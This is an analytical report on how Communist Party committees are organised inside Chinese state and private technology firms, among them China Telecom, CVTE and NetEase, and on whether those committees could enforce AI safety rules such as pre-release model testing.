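# Communist Party committees in Chinese technology firms, and whether they could enforce AI safety rules

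## How the Communist Party is organised inside Chinese workplaces

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and has more than 100 million members, grouped largely by workplace. A member who takes a job at a bank, university or software company normally joins the party unit there, pays dues through it and attends its meetings. These units, whatever their size, are called party organisations. They exist in ministries, schools, hospitals, research institutes, state firms (companies the state owns or controls) and most large private firms, including some that develop artificial intelligence.

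Each party organisation sits inside an employer but answers to a party body outside it, so it might be able to enforce AI safety rules set in Beijing. How much it could enforce depends on what it is allowed to decide in a given firm and whom it can punish.

### Branches, committees and secretaries

Under Article 30 of the party constitution, a workplace with three or more full party members must form a party organisation. The basic unit is the party branch, which English-language writers often call a party cell. In workplaces with many members, a party committee leads several branches. Party rules for state firms normally set the threshold for forming a committee at 100 members. Large private technology companies often have a similar structure, with a committee at headquarters and a branch in each business unit.

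Members elect the committee, either directly or through delegates, for a term of three to five years. A party secretary heads each committee or branch. The party body one level up vets the candidates before the election, and under Article 31 the elected secretary also needs its approval.

Higher party bodies make the real choice of party secretary and chair in major state firms. Both posts are on lists of positions whose holders these bodies appoint and remove, a system known as the nomenklatura. No such list covers the founder or chief executive of a private firm, and the party secretary there usually comes from the company's own staff. *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance* (2021), a brief by Scott Livingston for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2018 party regulation under which a private firm's branch should generally pick its secretary from management. This gives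 the post to someone with standing in the company, but the secretary's salary and promotion then depend on the owner whose conduct the party organisation has to watch.

### The party constitution and the Company Law

Article 33 of the party constitution gives party organisations different jobs in state and private firms. In a state firm, the party committee plays the leading role and discusses and decides major matters. In a private firm, the party organisation carries out party policy, leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League, protects the legitimate interests of all sides and promotes the firm's healthy development. It must also guide and supervise the firm in obeying state laws and regulations.

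If the government wrote a testing requirement for AI models into law, this duty of supervision would require the party organisation of every private developer to see that the firm complied. But Article 33 gives the party organisation of a private firm no power to make the firm's decisions, and does not let it block a product, open the firm's records or dismiss an executive.

In November 2026, Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, reaffirmed the party's stronger role in state firms. In an instruction, he called for the party's leadership to be better integrated into every stage of corporate governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *习近平对国有企业党的建设工作作出重要指示* (2026) ("Xi Jinping gives important instructions on party building in state firms").

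Party organisations also have a basis in state law, under Article 18 of the Company Law in force since 1 July 2024 (Article 19 in the previous version). Companies set them up in line with the party constitution and must provide the "necessary conditions" for their activities. The law does not define the phrase, but in practice it means a room, some working time and money. Under a 2014 notice from the party and the finance and tax authorities, firms can book the cost as a management expense. In companies that the state owns or controls, Article 170 also gives the party organisation a leading role and provides for it to discuss major business matters.

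CSIS traces the general duty to the first Company Law, of 1993, and judges that the authorities enforced it only lightly for nearly two decades. According to *Against Atrophy* (2019), a commentary on party organisations in private firms, the securities regulator issued a code in September 2018 that required companies listed in mainland China to establish a party organisation and support its activities. Many companies have also added charter clauses, which are passages in their articles of association that give the party organisation a stated role.

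### The party bodies above a firm

A private firm's party organisation normally reports to a local party committee, which may be that of a street, an industrial park, a district or a whole city, depending on the firm. At a press conference in October 2026, Huang Jianfa, a deputy head of the Central Committee's Organization Department, said that the task of local party committees includes making the main decisions for their area and ensuring that lower levels act on them (China Net, *黄建发：《决定》部署突出抓好新兴领域党的建设*, 2026, "Huang Jianfa: the resolution gives prominence to party building in emerging fields").

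Several party departments share the work. The Organization Department handles senior appointments and party membership. The United Front Work Department deals with influential people outside the party, including private entrepreneurs, and works closely with the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official chamber of commerce for private business. The Central Social Work Department, which the party added in 2023, coordinates party building in private and mixed-ownership firms, industry associations and the gig economy. Party building means recruiting members, forming party organisations and running their activities.

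Wu Hansheng, who became the first head of the Central Social Work Department in 2023, set out who is responsible for party building in emerging fields in *增强党在新兴领域号召力凝聚力影响力* ("Strengthening the party's appeal, cohesion and influence in emerging fields", 2026). The local party committee leads, the organisation department gives broad guidance and the social work department gives more specific guidance. Departments that oversee an industry promote the work in that industry, while the township, street or industrial park is responsible for its own territory. Wu also restated the principle that whoever manages an industry must manage party building in it, which would seem to give AI companies' regulators a role in party work too.

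So many supervisors can leave it unclear who must act. In the interview *持之以恒推进全面从严治党* (2026) ("Persevering with full and rigorous party self-governance"), Zhang Qiang, who runs the Organization Department's research office, said of the party hierarchy as a whole that the party had to prevent responsibility from hanging in mid-air and stop officials from passing it up or down. His remedies include reviews in which party secretaries account for party building at the levels below them. Such a review gives a secretary good reason to make sure that firms have party organisations, but no comparable reason to ask how those firms test their AI models.

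Discipline inspection bodies form a separate hierarchy. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection is at the top, with commissions below it in provinces, cities and counties. Larger party committees inside firms have their own discipline commission, or at least a member who handles discipline.

### Party discipline and state law

Party discipline is the set of rules that people accept when they join the party. A member who breaks them can receive a warning, a serious warning, removal from party posts, probation within the party or expulsion. Higher party bodies can also reorganise or dissolve a party organisation that seriously violates discipline. The effect of these penalties depends on the member's job. Expulsion normally ends the career of an official or the head of a state firm, and a criminal case often follows, but an engineer at a private company may lose little besides party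 membership.

Party rules bind only party members and party organisations. CSIS describes these rules as separate from state law and not binding on a commercial company. It says this explains the push for charter clauses, because a company is bound by its articles of association.

Suppose a city's party committee told the party committee of a private AI developer to hold back a model until it had passed a safety test. The secretary and the other party members would have to comply or face discipline. A founder who had never joined the party would have no legal duty to obey and could release the model anyway. A state regulator with authority over the product could stop the release by ordering the company to hold the model back, whether or not any party members worked there.

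In practice a founder would think hard before refusing, because the same city leaders have a say over subsidies, land and permits. But that leverage comes from their control of the local government, and they could use it just as well by phoning the founder. The firm's party committee would mainly help deliver the message, and perhaps report back on what the company did next.

Party discipline and legal enforcement are more closely linked in the state sector than in private firms. Since 2018 the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection has shared offices and staff with the National Supervisory Commission, a state body that can investigate and detain public officials. The supervisory commission also has authority over managers of state firms, including those who are not party members. It has authority over private managers mainly when they are involved in a corruption case, for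 instance because they are suspected of paying bribes.

### The two identities of the Cyberspace Administration

China's internet regulator is both a party body and a state body. It writes regulations, orders apps offline and fines companies under its state name, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The same staff also serve a party commission chaired by Xi, under the name Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Official documents call this "one institution with two nameplates", and since 2018 the party has placed the institution among the Central Committee's own bodies.

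The choice of name has legal consequences. A fine from the Cyberspace Administration rests on state law and binds the company whatever its managers' party status. The company can in principle challenge it through an administrative appeal or in court. An instruction from the party commission goes down through party committees and the officials who sit on them, and courts do not review it. So although the people who draft China's internet rules work inside the party's central apparatus, they can regulate a firm without going through its party organisation.

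### How many private firms have a party organisation

The share of private firms with a party organisation rose from about 6% in 2003 to 21% in 2010. In 2012 the Organization Department issued opinions on party building in private firms. They described the party organisation as a "fighting bastion" inside the firm. The organisation's tasks were to spread party policy, unite the employees, protect everyone's rights and interests, build an advanced company culture, help the business develop and support people's personal growth. The department also told local authorities to set up special agencies for this work, and asked firms to seek guidance from local party leaders on important management decisions.

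Reported coverage then rose quickly. CSIS cites Organization Department figures of 58.4% for 2013 and 73.1% for the end of 2017, the second from a 2018 report. By 2020, 92% of the 500 largest private firms had a party organisation.

These numbers do not form a single series. The 92% covers only very large companies, almost all of which will employ at least three party members, so it cannot show that coverage among ordinary firms kept rising after 2017. The other percentages are also based on fewer firms than they appear to be. The Organization Department counted about 1.88 million private firms with a party organisation at the end of 2017. If that was 73.1% of the total, the total was roughly 2.6 million. But Xi said in a November 2018 speech that China had more than 27 million private companies at the end of 2017, which would put coverage at about 7%.

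Several small firms in one office building or industrial park can also form a joint Party branch, and officials may then count each firm as covered. The rise from 21% to 58.4% in three years probably reflects changes in counting as well as new branches.

A party organisation's existence is also weak evidence of its power. Party officials want both organisational coverage, meaning that a unit exists, and work coverage, meaning that party activity reaches people. Neither measure shows whether managers consult the party organisation before they launch a product.

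There are signs of party influence in particular firms. According to *Against Atrophy*, party representatives in some foreign companies demanded input on layoffs and promotions in the years after 2015. At the internet company Tencent, a deputy party secretary led the information security team, which also handled "public opinion guidance", and eleven members of the party organisation were executives or heads of major departments. CSIS takes these details from a 2018 article on an Organization Department website, whose editors had strong reason to publicise the party's reach. Livingston infers that the party influences Tencent's operations more deeply than outsiders commonly assume. But he cautions that the presence of a party organisation does not amount to control, and that its influence has to be established firm by firm. The Tencent example also concerns political content, where the party's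 wishes are well known and its members need no technical training to apply them.

### The October 2026 resolution

The party's own leaders are dissatisfied with the results. At a meeting in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026, the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the party's internal discipline and organisation, published in English as Xinhua's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026). In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *中共中央关于持之以恒推进全面从严治党若干重大问题的决定* (2026), the committee conceded that party organisations and party work did not cover some fields completely or effectively enough, especially "emerging fields". It also described some basic-level party organisations as weak and lax.

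Xinhua's *CPC to promote Party building in emerging sectors* (2026) defines "emerging fields" to include private firms and businesses in new industries, as well as trade associations, community groups and about 84 million people in new forms of employment, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Much of the campaign concerns these workers and is unrelated to AI laboratories.

The later passages on companies are brief. As Wu quotes them, the party is to consolidate and improve its work in private firms, advance it by category in mixed-ownership firms, and strengthen it in platform companies and technology-innovation companies. His article adds detail on each:

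- In mixed-ownership firms, the party organisation's role should depend on the shareholding structure, the industry and the way the company is run.
- For internet platforms, the party should refine the practice of placing a company's party organisation under a higher-level party body, with regard to the company's size, standing in its industry and social influence.
- In technology-innovation companies, party officials should keep in closer touch with the firm, offer it services, guide its party work and draw its leading figures towards the party.

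The measure for platforms could matter most for enforcement, because a party committee that answers to city or provincial leaders has stronger political backing than one that answers to a street office. Wu's language on technology companies is mostly about winning people over. He wants three things in trade associations and similar bodies that he does not ask for in private technology companies: party-building requirements in the charter, cross-appointment (the same people serving in the party leadership and in management), and a political check by the party organisation on important activities.

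One reason for the weak base in emerging fields, according to Wu, is that party workers have few effective levers and few resources there. Jin Junming and Yu Julang, two researchers at Guangxi Normal University, were blunter in *Guangming Daily*'s *增强党在新兴领域号召力凝聚力影响力* (2026), a commentary with the same title as Wu's article. They wrote that many platform companies have set up the full structure of a party organisation but have not necessarily created a real bond between it and its members. They blamed officials' reliance on attendance rates and the numbers of meetings and branches. A firm can score well on all of these and still employ "invisible" members, who conceal their membership, and "pocket" members, who never register with a new party organisation after changing jobs. Jin and Yu would judge a party organisation by whether it helps members who run into trouble at work and can mediate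 between staff and employer. A party organisation could pass even this stricter test without having any say in what the company builds.

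## China Telecom: a state firm whose party committee reviews major decisions

China Telecom is one of China's three large state-owned phone and internet operators. Its parent group, owned by the central government, holds about 63% of the shares. Other investors, including several provincial state firms, hold the rest through the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges. The company had revenue of RMB 260.5 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

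China Telecom also develops AI through its research institute, TeleAI, which trains the TeleChat family of large language models. In 2024, TeleAI announced a trillion-parameter model that it had trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. For 2025, China Telecom reported RMB 34.5 billion of revenue from AI data centres. If a party committee can make any AI developer follow a safety rule, it should be able to do so at China Telecom, because the party has a say in both the firm's decisions and its executives' careers.

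### The charter clauses

The articles of association that China Telecom (2024) adopted in May 2024 set out the party's role in two short passages. Under Article 9, the company must set up party organisations, which have a core leadership role, and give them enough staff and money. Under Article 116, the board "shall seek advice from the Party organisations" before it decides on material issues. Under the slightly firmer Chinese text, which prevails over the translation, the board should listen to the party organisation's opinion beforehand. Neither version obliges the board to follow that opinion. Also under Article 116, the party organisation comments on the board's or general manager's nominees for senior posts, or recommends its own candidates.

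In November 2025 China Telecom proposed stronger wording in a new Article 10, under which the party organisation sets the direction, manages the overall situation and ensures implementation. It also "discusses and decides" major company matters in accordance with the regulations, wording that follows Article 33 of the party constitution. Another proposed amendment adds AI software development to the company's registered business.

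Shareholders voted on 16 December 2025 and rejected none of the proposals, according to China Telecom's *2025年第一次临时股东大会……决议公告* (2025) ("Resolutions of the first extraordinary shareholders' meeting of 2025"). A charter amendment needs two-thirds of the votes present, and the parent company alone held about 84% of those at the general meeting. Holders of the Hong Kong shares also voted separately as a class. The new charter took effect on approval, as China Telecom (2025) had announced.

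Some state firms' charters go into much more detail. China Eastern Airlines' charter, for example, has a whole chapter on the party committee. But the length of the text is a poor indicator of the committee's power, because party regulations bind the party members who run a state firm whatever its charter contains.

The charter gives the party's role a basis in company law, because shareholders can ask a court within 60 days to cancel a board decision that violates the charter. In principle, the state parent could use this right against a board that skipped party review, but replacing the directors would be much simpler.

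### The charter campaign of 2015–2017

The drive to write the party into company charters began in 2015, when the party and the government issued guiding opinions on the reform of state firms. That year the Central Committee also issued regulations on leading party members' groups, which are small bodies of appointed party members inside ministries and the largest central state firms. China Telecom's parent has one, which does the work of a party committee.

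Under the regulations, as CSIS describes them, members of such a group in a company should generally also sit on the board and in senior management. The group must discuss and decide certain major issues, including business strategy, large investments and how to carry out orders from higher party bodies, and then ensure that the company's managers act on its decisions.

In 2016 Xi said that China's modern state firms were distinctive because they integrated party leadership into every aspect of corporate governance and gave the party organisation a clear legal status. In 2017 the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the central government's stakes in these companies, announced that the 100 largest state firms had all amended their charters. In 74 of the companies it oversees, the head of the party group also chaired the board.

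Joint ventures with foreign companies were harder to change. In May 2018 the US-China Business Council complained that some state firms had asked foreign partners to let the party organisation approve critical matters before they went to the board. According to CSIS, companies and foreign trade groups had successfully resisted similar requests in 2017. A foreign partner can refuse because the state firm needs its consent, but small shareholders in China Telecom have far less leverage.

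The party has kept revising the requirements. In January 2020 it published a regulation that extended similar powers over personnel and decisions to party organisations in all state firms, and repeated that every state firm must write the party organisation into its charter. In September 2025 the satellite operator China Satcom proposed changes to its charter, citing new SASAC guidance on updating the party-building clauses. China Telecom's amendments followed two months later.

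### "Three majors, one big"

State firms use a list known as "three majors, one big" (三重一大) to determine which matters the leadership must discuss collectively. It covers:

- major decisions, such as the company's strategy, a restructuring or a merger;
- major appointments, including the heads of important departments and subsidiaries;
- major projects, such as a large investment or the purchase of important equipment;
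- large sums of money, above a limit that the firm sets.

The list began as an anti-corruption measure, meant to stop one boss from making such decisions alone. In 2010 the party and the government issued an opinion on how state firms should apply it. Boards had to consult the party committee before they took up anything on the list. Committee members who also sat on the board had to follow the committee's view there.

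The 2020 regulation requires the party committee to discuss major business matters before the board or the managers, whichever has the authority, decide them. These matters include strategy, large investments, important internal rules and major questions of workplace safety. "Workplace safety" here means preventing fires, explosions and similar accidents, so it does not obviously cover a dangerous AI model. But the regulation gives party committees in state firms a formal role in at least one kind of safety.

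### One decision, step by step

If China Telecom's managers wanted to spend several billion yuan on a computing cluster and train a much larger model on it, their proposal would normally pass through five stages.

1. The AI institute and the responsible executives draft a plan with a budget, a schedule and an account of the risks.
2. The party committee discusses the plan. Its members consider whether the project fits party policy and national plans, and whether it puts state money at risk. They can support it, send it back for changes or reject it.
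3. The chairman calls a board meeting. For a regular meeting the directors receive ten days' notice, along with the papers. If the investment amounts to 10% or more of the company's total assets, the board must also hire an outside consultancy. Two external directors can force a postponement if they find the papers inadequate.
4. The board votes. More than half of all the directors have to approve, and the chairman has a second vote in a tie.
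5. The managers build the cluster and start the training, while the party committee checks that they are carrying out the decision.

The board's vote makes the decision legally valid, but the party committee's discussion probably matters more. A plan the committee rejects will normally not reach the board, and one it supports arrives with the backing of the company's most senior people. At a March 2024 meeting, the board approved the annual accounts and the dividend plan, each by 11 votes to none, according to its announcement. Routine items like these would pass easily at most companies, so the votes are only weak evidence that the board defers to the party.

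The directors could in theory vote down a plan that the committee supports. Only four of the ten directors listed in China Telecom's *Corporate Information* for 2026 are executives, so the executives would need at least two more votes to approve it. But the parent company owns enough shares to choose most of the board. Under the charter, directors who take part in a decision that breaks the law and causes the company serious losses must compensate it, unless the minutes record their objection. Party committee members who are not on the board have no such liability.

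### The people on both bodies

Under cross-appointment, party committee members take seats on the board and in management, and directors and managers who are party members join the committee. Under the 2020 regulation, one person should generally be both chairman and party secretary. A general manager who is a party member normally becomes deputy secretary.

Ke Ruiwen is chairman and chief executive of China Telecom's listed company and party secretary of its parent group. Most other members of the party group are also senior executives. One exception is the head of a discipline team that the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection posts to the company.

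The party's central leadership itself uses the nomenklatura to choose the chairman, party secretary and general manager of about 50 of the most important central state firms, including China Telecom's parent. Each company then makes the appointments official through its own procedures.

In August 2015, the party swapped the chairmen of China Telecom and its competitor China Unicom, moving Wang Xiaochu to China Unicom and Chang Xiaobing to China Telecom. That December the discipline commission announced that it was investigating Chang, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to six years in prison for bribery. The party cannot transfer the founder of a private firm to a competitor in this way.

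### How much control the clauses give

In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), the legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied how companies listed in mainland China responded to the charter campaign. They examined amendments adopted from 2015 to 2018 and classified the clauses by content. Some clauses were symbolic, such as a statement that the company would have a party organisation and pay for its activities. Others gave the party organisation a say in business decisions or appointments.

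About 90% of the state firms amended their charters, compared with about 6% of the private firms. Private firms were not required to amend theirs, and those with political connections were more likely to do so. The private firms that made amendments mostly chose symbolic clauses. State firms' clauses also varied in strength, even though the party had given them a template.

The "noisy signaling" in the title refers to how hard such clauses are to interpret from outside. A company can adopt one to show loyalty and then carry on as before, or it can give the party organisation real influence without amending its charter. The 90% figure therefore shows that state firms complied with an instruction to amend their charters, but it does not measure how many decisions changed as a result.

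China Telecom's 2024 charter gave the party more than a symbolic role, since Article 116 covered both decisions and appointments. But most of the party's power over the company does not depend on that article, because the parent company could elect the directors and the party could choose the chairman even if the charter never mentioned the party.

Zeng (2024), in *Corporate Governance in China*, drew on 41 interviews from September 2020 to March 2021, including 14 with in-house lawyers at state firms. Zeng concludes that the party organisation is in effect the highest decision-making body in a state firm, because it controls senior appointments and major decisions. According to Zeng, the party began to shift control of state firms from the government to its own organisations in the early 2000s, and had largely finished by 2018.

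Zeng also argues that state firms have become effective tools of party policy and often do not put profit first. A firm that can give up profit for a policy goal can also accept the losses from delaying a model for safety reasons. However, the interviewees were lawyers and private entrepreneurs, and many may never have attended a party committee meeting. They are better placed to say which body makes the final decision than how carefully it examines a proposal.

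### Insiders supervising themselves

Even a party committee that dominates a company can be a poor check on it. Most of the members who review the training plan at stage two are company executives, and some may have approved the draft at stage one. If they underestimated a risk as managers, they are unlikely to notice the mistake as committee members.

Lin addressed this problem in a separate article, *Institutionalizing Political Influence in Business* (2021), whose subtitle refers to "insider control", where a company's managers escape effective supervision by its owners. Party review could make insider control worse. A chairman who is also party secretary leads the discussion in both bodies, so a deputy who objects has to oppose the same boss in both. Outside directors, who might have asked harder questions, receive a plan that the party has already approved.

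The main reply is that these insiders depend on people outside the company. Higher party bodies decide whether to promote the chairman, keep him in his post or investigate him. An executive who ignored a clear instruction from Beijing could lose his career. The head of the discipline team also answers to the central commission and does not depend on the chairman for promotion.

This is a good reply about obedience to orders, but it is less convincing about supervision, because higher party bodies can only punish what they find out about, and much of their information comes from the executives themselves. Chang had been both chairman and party secretary at China Unicom, so the party group there was badly placed to expose him, and the investigation came from outside.

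How well the system works would therefore depend on how easily an outsider could check whether the company had obeyed an order. It would be easy to check an order not to release a model until the national laboratory has tested it, and a chairman would take a serious personal risk by ignoring it. But an order to make sure that the model cannot escape human control would leave the judgement to the company's own engineers and executives, who also want to finish the model on time.

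### What the committee could order about a model in training

Before the training began, China Telecom's party committee could refuse to support the budget until the plan included tests for severe dangers, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. It could also ask for a separate safety team and recommend a head who did not report to the people training the model.

Once training was under way, the committee could tell the executives to pause it, restrict access to the model or bring in outside testers. The executives would issue this as an ordinary management instruction, which would bind every engineer on the project, including those who are not party members. If the head of the AI institute resisted, the committee could arrange a replacement. Most of this would not need a board vote, because managers run daily operations.

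It is less certain that the question would reach the committee at all. A new computing cluster clearly counts as a major project, but the release of an updated model might not if it costs little and the managers regard it as routine. The company could solve this by requiring party review for the release of its most capable models. Even without such a change, an instruction from Beijing would reach the party group, which has to discuss how to carry out orders from above.

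The committee's members have mostly made their careers running a telecommunications network, and few of them could judge from a test report whether a model was dangerous. They would probably rely on the institute that built the model, unless the order named an independent tester.

Committee members also have reasons to keep the training going. SASAC has been pressing central state firms to develop and use AI, so a committee that stopped a costly run on its own initiative would have to explain the delay to the people who decide its members' next jobs. If those same people ordered the stop, the chairman could halt the run that day.

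## NetEase and CVTE: party committees in private technology firms

Party officials appoint the chairman of China Telecom and decide his next job, but they don't appoint the founder of a private company. A party committee in a private firm therefore has to rely on persuasion, the positions its members hold in the firm, or help from outside officials. A 2026 study in the *Journal of Current Chinese Affairs* examined four private firms in Guangdong, the southern province where many of China's electronics and internet companies are based. Two of them, CVTE and NetEase, are technology companies that also develop AI. CVTE makes interactive screens for classrooms and meeting rooms, and NetEase runs online games, a news portal and a music service.

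The study relies on unrecorded interviews from September 2023, so its findings depend on the researchers' notes and on what people at the firms chose to tell them. A manager has reason to understate the party's role if foreign investors might hear the answer, and to overstate it if officials might.

Guangdong may also be unusual. Sayari's *Chinese Communist Party Cells in Private Companies*, a blog post from a company that sells corporate data, reports a 2018 survey by the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce. Among private firms that could have formed a party organisation, 48.3% had one. The share was 58.7% in the north-west and 31.4% in southern China, the lowest of any region. The post attributes the difference to firms in the less entrepreneurial north-west depending more on good relations with local government.

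The two technology companies have very different numbers of party members for their size:

| | CVTE | NetEase |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 6,000 | about 30,000 |
| Party members | about 1,700 | 1,331 |
| Members as a share of staff | 28% | 4% |
| Party branches | 17 | 22 |

About 7% of China's population belongs to the party, so NetEase's share is surprisingly low for a company that hires many graduates. Zeng reports that 1,200 of the roughly 1,800 college students who joined Tencent in 2017 were party members. Some party members at NetEase may never have moved their registration to the company, or the count may leave out members in other provinces. In either case, NetEase's party committee has authority over only a small part of the workforce.

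### CVTE: a risk director on the party committee

CVTE's party committee has seven members. The member who handles party discipline is also the company's director of risk control, so if the risk staff found that a product was dangerous, someone on the committee would probably be among the first to know.

This could make the committee better informed than one made up of personnel and public relations staff. But the risk director works for the company and would have to raise the problem with the managers who set the department's budget. The head of China Telecom's discipline team, by contrast, does not depend on the chairman.

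Neither CVTE's chief executive nor any of its directors sits on the party committee. In a state firm, cross-appointment gives the committee votes on the board. CVTE's committee has no such votes, so it would have to persuade the chief executive and directors. They answer mainly to the owners, and six individual shareholders act in concert, according to a CVTE notice to investors (2024).

CVTE has trained its own large language model. It also sells schools a system that uses AI to assess lessons, which had produced more than 150,000 reports in over 2,000 schools by the end of 2024, according to CVTE's *2024年环境、社会及管治（ESG）报告* (2025) ("2024 environmental, social and governance report"). If this system failed, it might give teachers bad advice or leak classroom data, which are real harms but far less severe than the dangers that frontier safety rules address.

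The same report describes three levels of responsibility for environmental, social and governance matters. The board and its strategy committee set goals and oversee risk assessment. Below them, a management committee that includes the chief executive and the heads of the business groups evaluates the main issues, and a working group carries out the decisions. CVTE's list of 26 issues includes data security, risk management and the ethics of science and technology. The party committee is not part of this structure, so its members would have to influence an AI safety decision through their ordinary jobs.

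China's interim measures on generative AI required CVTE to file its model with the authorities, a duty the state imposed without going through the party committee. CVTE completed the filing on 28 March 2024, six months after the interviews for the Guangdong study, so the study cannot show whether the party committee took any interest in the filing.

Seewo, CVTE's education subsidiary, treats party work as part of corporate responsibility. The contents page of its *2022 年社会责任报告* ("2022 social responsibility report") lists party building in a chapter on responsible operations, between business ethics and green management. A company can take all three seriously without letting the people responsible for them block a product.

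### NetEase: no say in business, but 200 suggestions on content

NetEase's party secretary is one of the company's twelve vice presidents. As at CVTE, neither the chief executive nor any board member belongs to the party committee. NetEase's *2024 Annual Report* lists five directors, four of them independent. The fifth is William Lei Ding, the founder and chief executive. A vice president who wanted to stop a product on the party's behalf would have to convince Ding or appeal to someone with authority over him.

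NetEase's listed parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. China's Company Law, which includes an article on party organisations, applies to companies formed in mainland China, so it covers NetEase's Chinese subsidiaries but not the parent.

NetEase says its party organisation has no say in commercial decisions. Yet the study also describes a patrol team, guided by the party committee, that has made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising, and dropping an advertisement can cost the company money. NetEase's statement could still be true if "commercial decisions" means choices such as which game to develop and if managers can reject the team's suggestions. The number of suggestions shows that the team was active, but not how many of them managers accepted or how many problems the company's own moderators would have caught.

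Managers have good reason to listen to a patrol team on this subject. Since the State Council issued rules on internet services in September 2000, internet companies have had a formal duty to manage what people say on their platforms. They must record users' violations, give information to the police and other bodies on request, and pay for their own moderators. A party member who spots a forbidden article may save the company from a penalty.

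Ma Aifang and Hu Yong (2025), in *中國民營互聯網企業的「非正式」監管* ("The 'informal' regulation of China's private internet companies"), treat party building as a kind of informal regulation. They define formal regulation as state bodies applying binding rules and penalizing those who break them. Informal regulation can come from other bodies and can work through non-binding rules. They say party building serves several purposes at once, including supervising a company, influencing its decisions, bringing successful entrepreneurs into the party and recommending party members for important jobs. They think it supplements formal regulation and lets the government supervise internet companies more flexibly.

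NetEase's patrol team fits this description well. The team makes suggestions, while a regulator can punish the company if it publishes something forbidden. The arrangement would be easy to extend to AI content rules. A similar team could read a chatbot's answers and flag politically sensitive ones, much as NetEase's team does with news articles.

Such a team would find frontier safety rules harder to apply. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a company needs specialists to test it thoroughly, preferably before its release. If no law required the tests, managers who accepted the team's suggestion to delay the release would give up revenue without avoiding any penalty.

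### Closer ties at Tencent and looser ones in small firms

Some technology companies have brought party and management much closer together. According to Zeng, Tencent's party secretary in 2018 was a senior vice president, and its deputy secretaries included the heads of information security, online media and public policy. Party members made up 80% of the information security team. Team leaders and core technical staff made up more than 80% of the company's new party members.

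If the party wanted people inside an AI developer who understood the technology and took party discipline seriously, this would be a promising place to find them. But even at Tencent, Zeng could not establish whether the party organisation had any part in the company's main strategic decisions. The deputy secretaries' departments mostly dealt with content and government relations, where managers would have had to take the party's wishes into account anyway.

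In 2018 Elliott Zaagman, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that leading internet platforms were increasingly emphasizing the chief executive's role as head of the party committee. Party officials also expected executives to follow the principle of "one post, double duty", which makes them answerable for the party's interests as well as the company's. At CVTE and NetEase, by contrast, the chief executive is not on the committee. An executive who heads the committee can act on its conclusions at once but has to supervise himself. A vice president or risk director can object more independently but cannot make the decision.

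The other two firms in the Guangdong study are smaller, and in small firms the party organisation usually matters less. Private firms with a party organisation in 2018 had on average 569 employees and were 15 years old, according to All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce figures cited by Zeng. Zeng's interviewees, who included seven private entrepreneurs and eight in-house lawyers at non-state companies, described party organisations in most private firms as a token presence. Companies held enough activities to pass inspections by higher party bodies. Some entrepreneurs attended political study sessions but regarded them as a formality. One interviewee knew of party organisations that seemed to take part in decisions while the majority shareholders kept control.

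Officials had also suggested at meetings that private companies give the party organisation a role in governance. The interviewees said the vast majority of firms ignored this because it was only a suggestion.

### Charter clauses after 2018

By 2022, about half of listed private firms had a charter clause on the party, up from 5% in 2018. Of the firms with a clause, 82% used the standard wording. Only 18%, or about 9% of all listed private firms, gave the party more than the standard wording does.

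Much of the increase probably came from a change in January 2022, when the securities regulator added an article on party organisations to its model articles of association for listed companies. The article repeats the Company Law's general duties on party organisations, so a firm that copied it into its charter took on almost no new obligations, and the party organisation gained no right to see a business plan before the board did.

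This also helps reconcile the figures with Zeng's interviews from 2020 and 2021. Private firms could ignore officials who wanted the party in corporate governance, then adopt a standard sentence a year or two later that did not change their governance.

As a sign of pressure on private firms, *Against Atrophy* cites a finding by the Asian Corporate Governance Association that more than 180 Chinese companies amended their charters to give the party a formal role between 2015 and the summer of 2017. But state firms may account for most of the 180, because the party was ordering them to amend their charters in those years.

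Overlap between party posts and company posts is more common than strong charter clauses. In 58.4% of listed private firms, at least one member of the party organisation sits on the board or in management. A firm like CVTE could count towards this figure because its risk director sits on its party committee, even though no board member does. The figure also does not distinguish managers who took on party posts from party officials who joined management, although only the latter would add someone new to the company's decision-making.

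### Whether party organisations make firms more law-abiding

Researchers have also compared firms with and without party organisations on outcomes such as audit quality, employee protection, green innovation and legal violations. If party organisations made private firms keep more careful accounts or break fewer laws, they might also make AI developers follow safety rules, for example by testing their models more carefully.

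Firms with party organisations are hard to compare with other firms because they differ in many ways. They tend to be older and larger, and larger firms usually have more lawyers, better accountants and more formal personnel policies. They are also more common in some industries than others. According to Sayari, 61.7% of eligible manufacturers had a party organisation in 2018, compared with 26.2% of eligible wholesalers and retailers, so a simple comparison would partly reflect differences between industries.

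An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose there are 1,000 large firms and 1,000 small ones, and party organisations do not affect anyone's behaviour. Each year 5% of the large firms and 15% of the small ones break the law. 90% of the large firms and 30% of the small ones have party organisations.

- Of the 1,200 firms with a party organisation, 900 are large and 300 are small. They commit 45 + 45 = 90 violations, a rate of 7.5%.
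- Of the 800 firms without one, 100 are large and 700 are small. They commit 5 + 105 = 110 violations, a rate of about 13.8%.

Firms with a party organisation would seem to break the law just over half as often as other firms, even though the organisations had done nothing. Researchers can correct for this by comparing firms of the same size, age and industry. Correcting for the founder's motives is much harder because they rarely appear in company data.

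Ma and Hu's work suggests that these motives matter a great deal. They studied party building at China's 100 leading internet companies of 2020 and found that most were clearly pragmatic, taking part actively when it was useful or necessary to them. Companies that did not need the political protection, such as those that earned most of their revenue abroad, were less keen. According to Zaagman, Xu Zewei, a party member who founded the financial technology company 91finance, told the *Financial Times* in 2018 that party building "has always been very good for corporate development".

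A founder who wants to stay on good terms with officials may set up an active party committee and also take more care over taxes, insurance and pollution. The founder's caution would then explain both the strong party organisation and the good compliance record. Studies that compare a firm before and after it forms a party organisation or amends its charter have the same problem, because the founder may have chosen that moment to improve the company's political standing in other ways too.

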